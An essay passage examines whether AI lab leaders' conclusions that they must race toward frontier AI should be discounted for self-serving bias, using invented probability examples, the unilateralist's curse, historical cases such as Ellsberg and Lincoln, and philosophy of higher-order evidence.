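*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) examines when it is reasonable to discount someone's opinion because you suspect bias. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can give his opinion less weight if fathers tend to misjudge their children's playing, he is Aksel's father, and you know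 of nothing that would counteract the tendency. But you may have to take him seriously if he judges such contests for a living and has trained himself not to favour his own students.

Ballantyne rules out inferring that a person is biased just because we think he is wrong. Anyone could use that inference to dismiss every opponent. A critic makes it when he argues that Amodei must be fooling himself because a clear-headed man would have stopped. The critic needs evidence of bias that doesn't assume the answer, such as a large shareholding, and a reason to think that shareholdings distort this kind of judgement. Even then, Ballantyne notes, a biased person is more likely to be wrong but may still be right.

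### What a lab's conclusion is worth

The more often the lab would conclude that racing is necessary even if it weren't, the less weight its conclusion deserves. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an informed outsider who knows nothing of the lab's deliberations puts the chance that racing is necessary at 20%. Suppose also that when racing is necessary, the lab concludes so 95% of the time.

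In 100 such situations, racing is necessary in 20, and the lab recognises 19 of them. In the other 80, a clear-headed lab wrongly concludes that it must race 10% of the time, or 8 times, so 19 of its 27 conclusions that it must race are right, or about 70%. A biased lab makes this mistake 60% of the time, or 48 times, so 19 of its 67 conclusions are right, or about 28%. Even if the two labs wrote identical memos, the clear-headed lab's memo would be much better evidence that racing is necessary.

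Whether 70% is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly racing is twice as bad as wrongly stopping, a lab should race only when the chance that racing is necessary is more than two in three. The clear-headed lab barely meets that threshold, and the biased lab falls short of it. The table shows how the threshold changes as one mistake becomes worse relative to the other, with the other numbers kept the same.

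| Harm of wrongly racing, compared with wrongly stopping | Chance of necessity needed to race | How often the lab can afford to conclude wrongly that it must race |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 33% | 48% |
| Equally bad | 50% | 24% |
| Twice as bad | 67% | 12% |
| Ten times as bad | 91% | 2% |

The ratio in the last row comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote of criminal trials that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The biased lab fails on every row, including the one where stopping by mistake is the worse error. Buterin thinks anybody with more than medium confidence about where AI is going is "totally crazy". If he is right, few labs could honestly claim 91%, or even 67%.

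A defender of racing will object to the 20% starting figure. Someone who starts at 60% would be at about 70% after hearing the biased lab's conclusion, and could let it race. The objection is fair, but the dispute is then about the starting figure, which outsiders can help settle without trusting the lab. They can also examine the lab's reasoning. A reviewer with no stake in the matter might agree with a true claim of necessity 80% of the time and with a false one 20% of the time. For someone who started at 20%, that reviewer's agreement with the lab raises the chance that the claim is true from 28% to 61%. If a second such reviewer, whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, also agrees, it rises to 86%.

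Nobody has measured how often any real lab wrongly concludes that it must race. The experiments on self-serving judgement found effects ranging from large to none, so we can't estimate the rate from them. Any critic or employee who is sure whether Anthropic resembles the biased lab is guessing.

### What sincerity proves

The natural defence against a charge of bias is to show that the accused person is sincere. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) gathers evidence of sincerity in reply to cynics who think AI companies warn of extinction to make their products sound impressive, to distract people from nearer harms, or to get smaller competitors banned.

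Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. He hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the question "How do we win?"

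People with less to gain share the fear. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

This is very strong evidence against the cynics, but the corrupted-hardware argument concerns Amodei's belief that Anthropic should be at the frontier. He thought AI was dangerous long before he had a company, so his company can't have caused that belief. But in 2017 his answer to the arms race was cooperation between companies, and he came to favour leading the race after he had a stake in it. He may have changed his mind for a good reason, since Hedley's story is about an attempt at cooperation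 that failed. But because the new view and the stake arrived at about the same time, we can't tell from his early record how much the stake influenced him. Independent experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the inventors of modern AI, share his fear, but they responded by warning the public, so their agreement doesn't support his case for racing.

Evidence that a leader is sincere can even raise the probability that he has deceived himself. An observer might start out thinking it equally likely that the leader is lying, has deceived himself, or sees clearly. If one liar in five could produce a record as convincing as Amodei's, and anyone who believed his own words would have such a record, then seeing it should lower the observer's probability that the leader is lying from 33% to 9%. The probabilities that he has deceived himself and that he sees clearly each rise to 45%,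 because the record fits both equally well.

If the leader has looked for bias in himself and found none, that is only weak evidence that he is unbiased. People often report that they are less prone to bias than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. According to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022), even children do this.

Whether people at the labs are sincere does matter for how others should deal with them. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, accused Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind of serious scandals in the closing weeks of 2026. He also thought public pressure on such companies had worked remarkably well, partly because many people inside them want to do the right thing. People who have sincerely misjudged something can respond to a good argument as well as to the threat of losing staff and customers, whereas liars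 would respond only to the threat.

### Five honest labs

Labs can race too often even if none of them is biased at all. Suppose five labs are each deciding whether to take some dangerous step, such as letting AI systems redesign themselves without supervision, and the step would in fact do more harm than good. Every lab cares only about the common good, decides independently, and gets the answer right 80% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. So there is a 67% chance that at least one of them goes ahead. In general, if each of *N* labs has a chance *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

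1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With ten labs it would be 89%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Stuart Armstrong, 2016) describes the auction version: the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Where any one group can act alone, the most optimistic group decides for everybody, and the more groups there are, the more that group is likely to have overestimated the benefit of acting.

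One of their examples concerns Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left the Manhattan Project. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody, and other physicists may well have made the same decision. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later came to think that he had overestimated the German threat.

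The calculation assumes that the labs' mistakes are independent, but they aren't, since the labs hire one another's staff and read the same research. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance that somebody wrongly went ahead would fall to 20%. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the step is equally good or bad whoever takes it, which anyone making the worse-actor argument would reject. A developer can add that the curse has already taken effect, because somebody has started the race and one more careful company won't change that. This reply is reasonable from a lab joining a race already under way, but much weaker from a lab about to take a step that nobody else has taken.

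The curse also makes it harder to stop racing. Bostrom and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies when any one member of a group can block a plan, as with a veto in the UN Security Council. Suppose a pause would be good for the world but works only if all five labs join, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing. The pause then fails about 67% of the time, even if no lab is selfish.

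The proposed remedy for the unilateralist's curse is a principle of conformity, under which each group becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. To keep the chance that at least one of five independent labs goes wrong at 20%, each lab's own chance would have to be about 4%. A lab can move in that direction by imagining that the other four have all judged the step too dangerous, and asking whether it would still go ahead. The online essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the curse isn't inevitable whenever several groups can act, because groups can allow for it.

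A majority vote among the five labs would work better still. They would wrongly go ahead only about 6% of the time, again assuming independent mistakes. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. But Bostrom and colleagues noticed that polling only those able to act leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among frontier labs would leave out everyone who had decided not to start one.

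### When restraint is the convenient choice

The labs' defenders can also suspect the critics of bias, because critics gain attention and admiration from being right about a catastrophe. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Yudkowsky warned that he had seen people harmed by learning about biases, because it gave them more ways to argue against anything they didn't like.

When two sides have equal and opposite biases, their opinions cancel out once both are discounted. The biased lab's conclusion raised the chance that racing is necessary from 20% to 28%. A critic with the opposite bias recognises an unnecessary race 95% of the time but also condemns 60% of the necessary ones. If the critic says that racing is unnecessary, the chance falls back to exactly 20%. People then have to decide on the evidence that doesn't depend on either opinion. If wrongly racing is twice as bad as wrongly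 stopping, they should stop if the starting figure is 20% and race if it is 70%.

Critics, like developers, differ in how much they have at stake. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his November newsletter that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, pledged to donate his shares in the company. The pledge removes most of any financial motive for his views but not the reputational one. It also proves that he is sincere, but sincerity protects him from self-deception no better than it protects Amodei.

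Self-interest can also favor restraint. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking every lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He registered his AI company, xAI, that same month, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. A lab in the lead might also like a pause, because it could keep rivals from catching up. Officials who license medicines have a different incentive to hold back, because the public blames them for a harmful drug they approved and rarely notices the patients who died waiting for a good one.

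The discount should therefore apply to whichever conclusion benefits the person who reaches it. For the head of a leading lab, that is usually the conclusion that his company should carry on. But a critic who distrusts Amodei's reasons for racing should also examine his reasons for slowing the industry down, because the slowdown he proposes might protect Anthropic's position.

### Emergencies

If people had always refused to act on their own judgement of the greater good, some acts we are now glad of would not have happened. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to their own view. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so he would have kept quiet if he had deferred to an imagined vote among his colleagues. *The Unilateralist's "Curse"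 Is Mostly Good* emphasises their admission that the historical record may not favour conformity.

They reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the public. The corrupted-hardware argument gives even less reason to condemn him, because he expected to go to prison. Many admired rule-breakers suffered greatly for what they did, so self-interest doesn't explain their reasoning well.

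Leaders who gained power by breaking a rule are a harder case. In April 1861, when rebels were threatening to cut Washington off from the rest of the Union, Abraham Lincoln let his generals hold people without bringing them before a judge, though the Constitution seems to leave that decision to Congress. He ignored a ruling against him by the chief justice. Many people have since thought he was right. A president who had sworn never to trust his own reasons for taking more power would not have done what Lincoln did.

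Whether a flat ban on such reasoning is worthwhile depends on how common real emergencies are. The table shows the total harm over 100 occasions for the same biased and clear-headed labs, counting one unit each time a lab wrongly stops and two each time it wrongly races.

| Occasions that truly require racing | Never race | Biased lab decides for itself | Clear-headed lab decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
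| 20 of 100 | 20 | 97 | 17 |
| 60 of 100 | 60 | 51 | 11 |

When emergencies are rare, the ban leaves the clear-headed lab 3 units worse off and the biased lab 77 units better off. A lab that can't tell which it is should accept the ban if it sees more than about a 4% chance that it is biased. When emergencies are common, the ban is worse for both. So developers who think a worse actor is nearly always about to win have a reason to reject a firm rule, and people who think such situations are rare have a strong reason to want one. Whichever view is right, a lab can also follow Lincoln's example. He explained himself to Congress that July, and in 1863 Congress passed a law authorising such suspensions.

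### Doubting the mind that does the doubting

Someone at the lab still has to estimate how biased the lab is, how rare emergencies are and whether the rule applies today, using the same judgment the rule is meant to restrain. Philosophers study this difficulty as a problem of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well a person is reasoning rather than about the subject itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a pilot called Aisha. She reads her gauges and correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. At that altitude, pilots get such calculations right only half the time. Her gauges still show that she has enough fuel, but it seems reckless for her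 to remain confident.

Many philosophers think that someone who does a calculation and then learns she may have hypoxia should lower her confidence in the answer, and that she can't use the calculation itself to dismiss the worry. Even if her answer is right, it would be bad reasoning to conclude from it that she must be immune to hypoxia. A lab makes the same mistake if it decides that it can't be biased in its own favour because it really is the most careful lab.

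Some who disagree say Aisha should believe whatever her gauges support and ignore the worry, while others say she should believe both that she has enough fuel and that she has probably reasoned badly. Sophie Horowitz objected that a person who keeps trusting doubtful conclusions could use them to build up an excellent track record. Aisha would check each calculation against her own belief about the fuel, find that they always matched, and conclude that high altitude had never affected her reasoning. A lab does something similar if it grades its past decisions by its own judgement of how they turned out.

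Hypoxia would give Aisha reason to doubt her calculation whichever answer it gave, but self-interest gives a developer special reason for doubt only when the answer suits him. As Christensen pointed out, someone reading the same gauges from the ground has no reason to distrust the calculation, so Aisha can radio her figures down. Likewise, a lab can show people with no financial stake in the lab whatever parts of its reasoning it is able to disclose.

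Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argued that any rule about when to distrust one's reasoning is open to the same distrust. Either that rule needs a further rule about when to trust it, and so on without end, or there must be some rule that nobody may doubt. Adam Elga accepts a rule that nobody may doubt. Christensen thinks people should keep following their rule about distrust even when they have reason to doubt it. Schoenfield (2022) argues that reasoning aimed only at the truth can't settle when to give in to self-doubt, so nobody can justify doing it in cases like Aisha's without going on to doubt everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of a witness who saw a murderer at close range and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident. It isn't obvious what general rule would tell her how far to trust her eyes.

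These are serious problems for anyone who wants the corrupted-hardware argument to settle what a developer should *believe*, but they matter less for what he should do. If a nearer airport is in range, and running out of fuel is much worse than arriving late, Aisha can turn towards it without deciding whether her calculation was right. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". An Anthropic researcher could still believe that her lab should race while accepting that the decision shouldn't be hers.

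Caution can be a proper response to self-doubt even when the original reasoning was perfectly good, as González de Prado argues in *Dispossessing Defeat*. A clear-headed lab does slightly worse under a ban than it would by trusting itself, but it can't know beforehand that it is clear-headed.

People also judge better at some times than at others, which is the reason for fixing a rule in advance. "Stop if the model fails this test" takes less judgement to apply than "race if that is best for the world". But such a rule works only if the developer can't easily set it aside, and Anthropic kept the right to amend its own rule.
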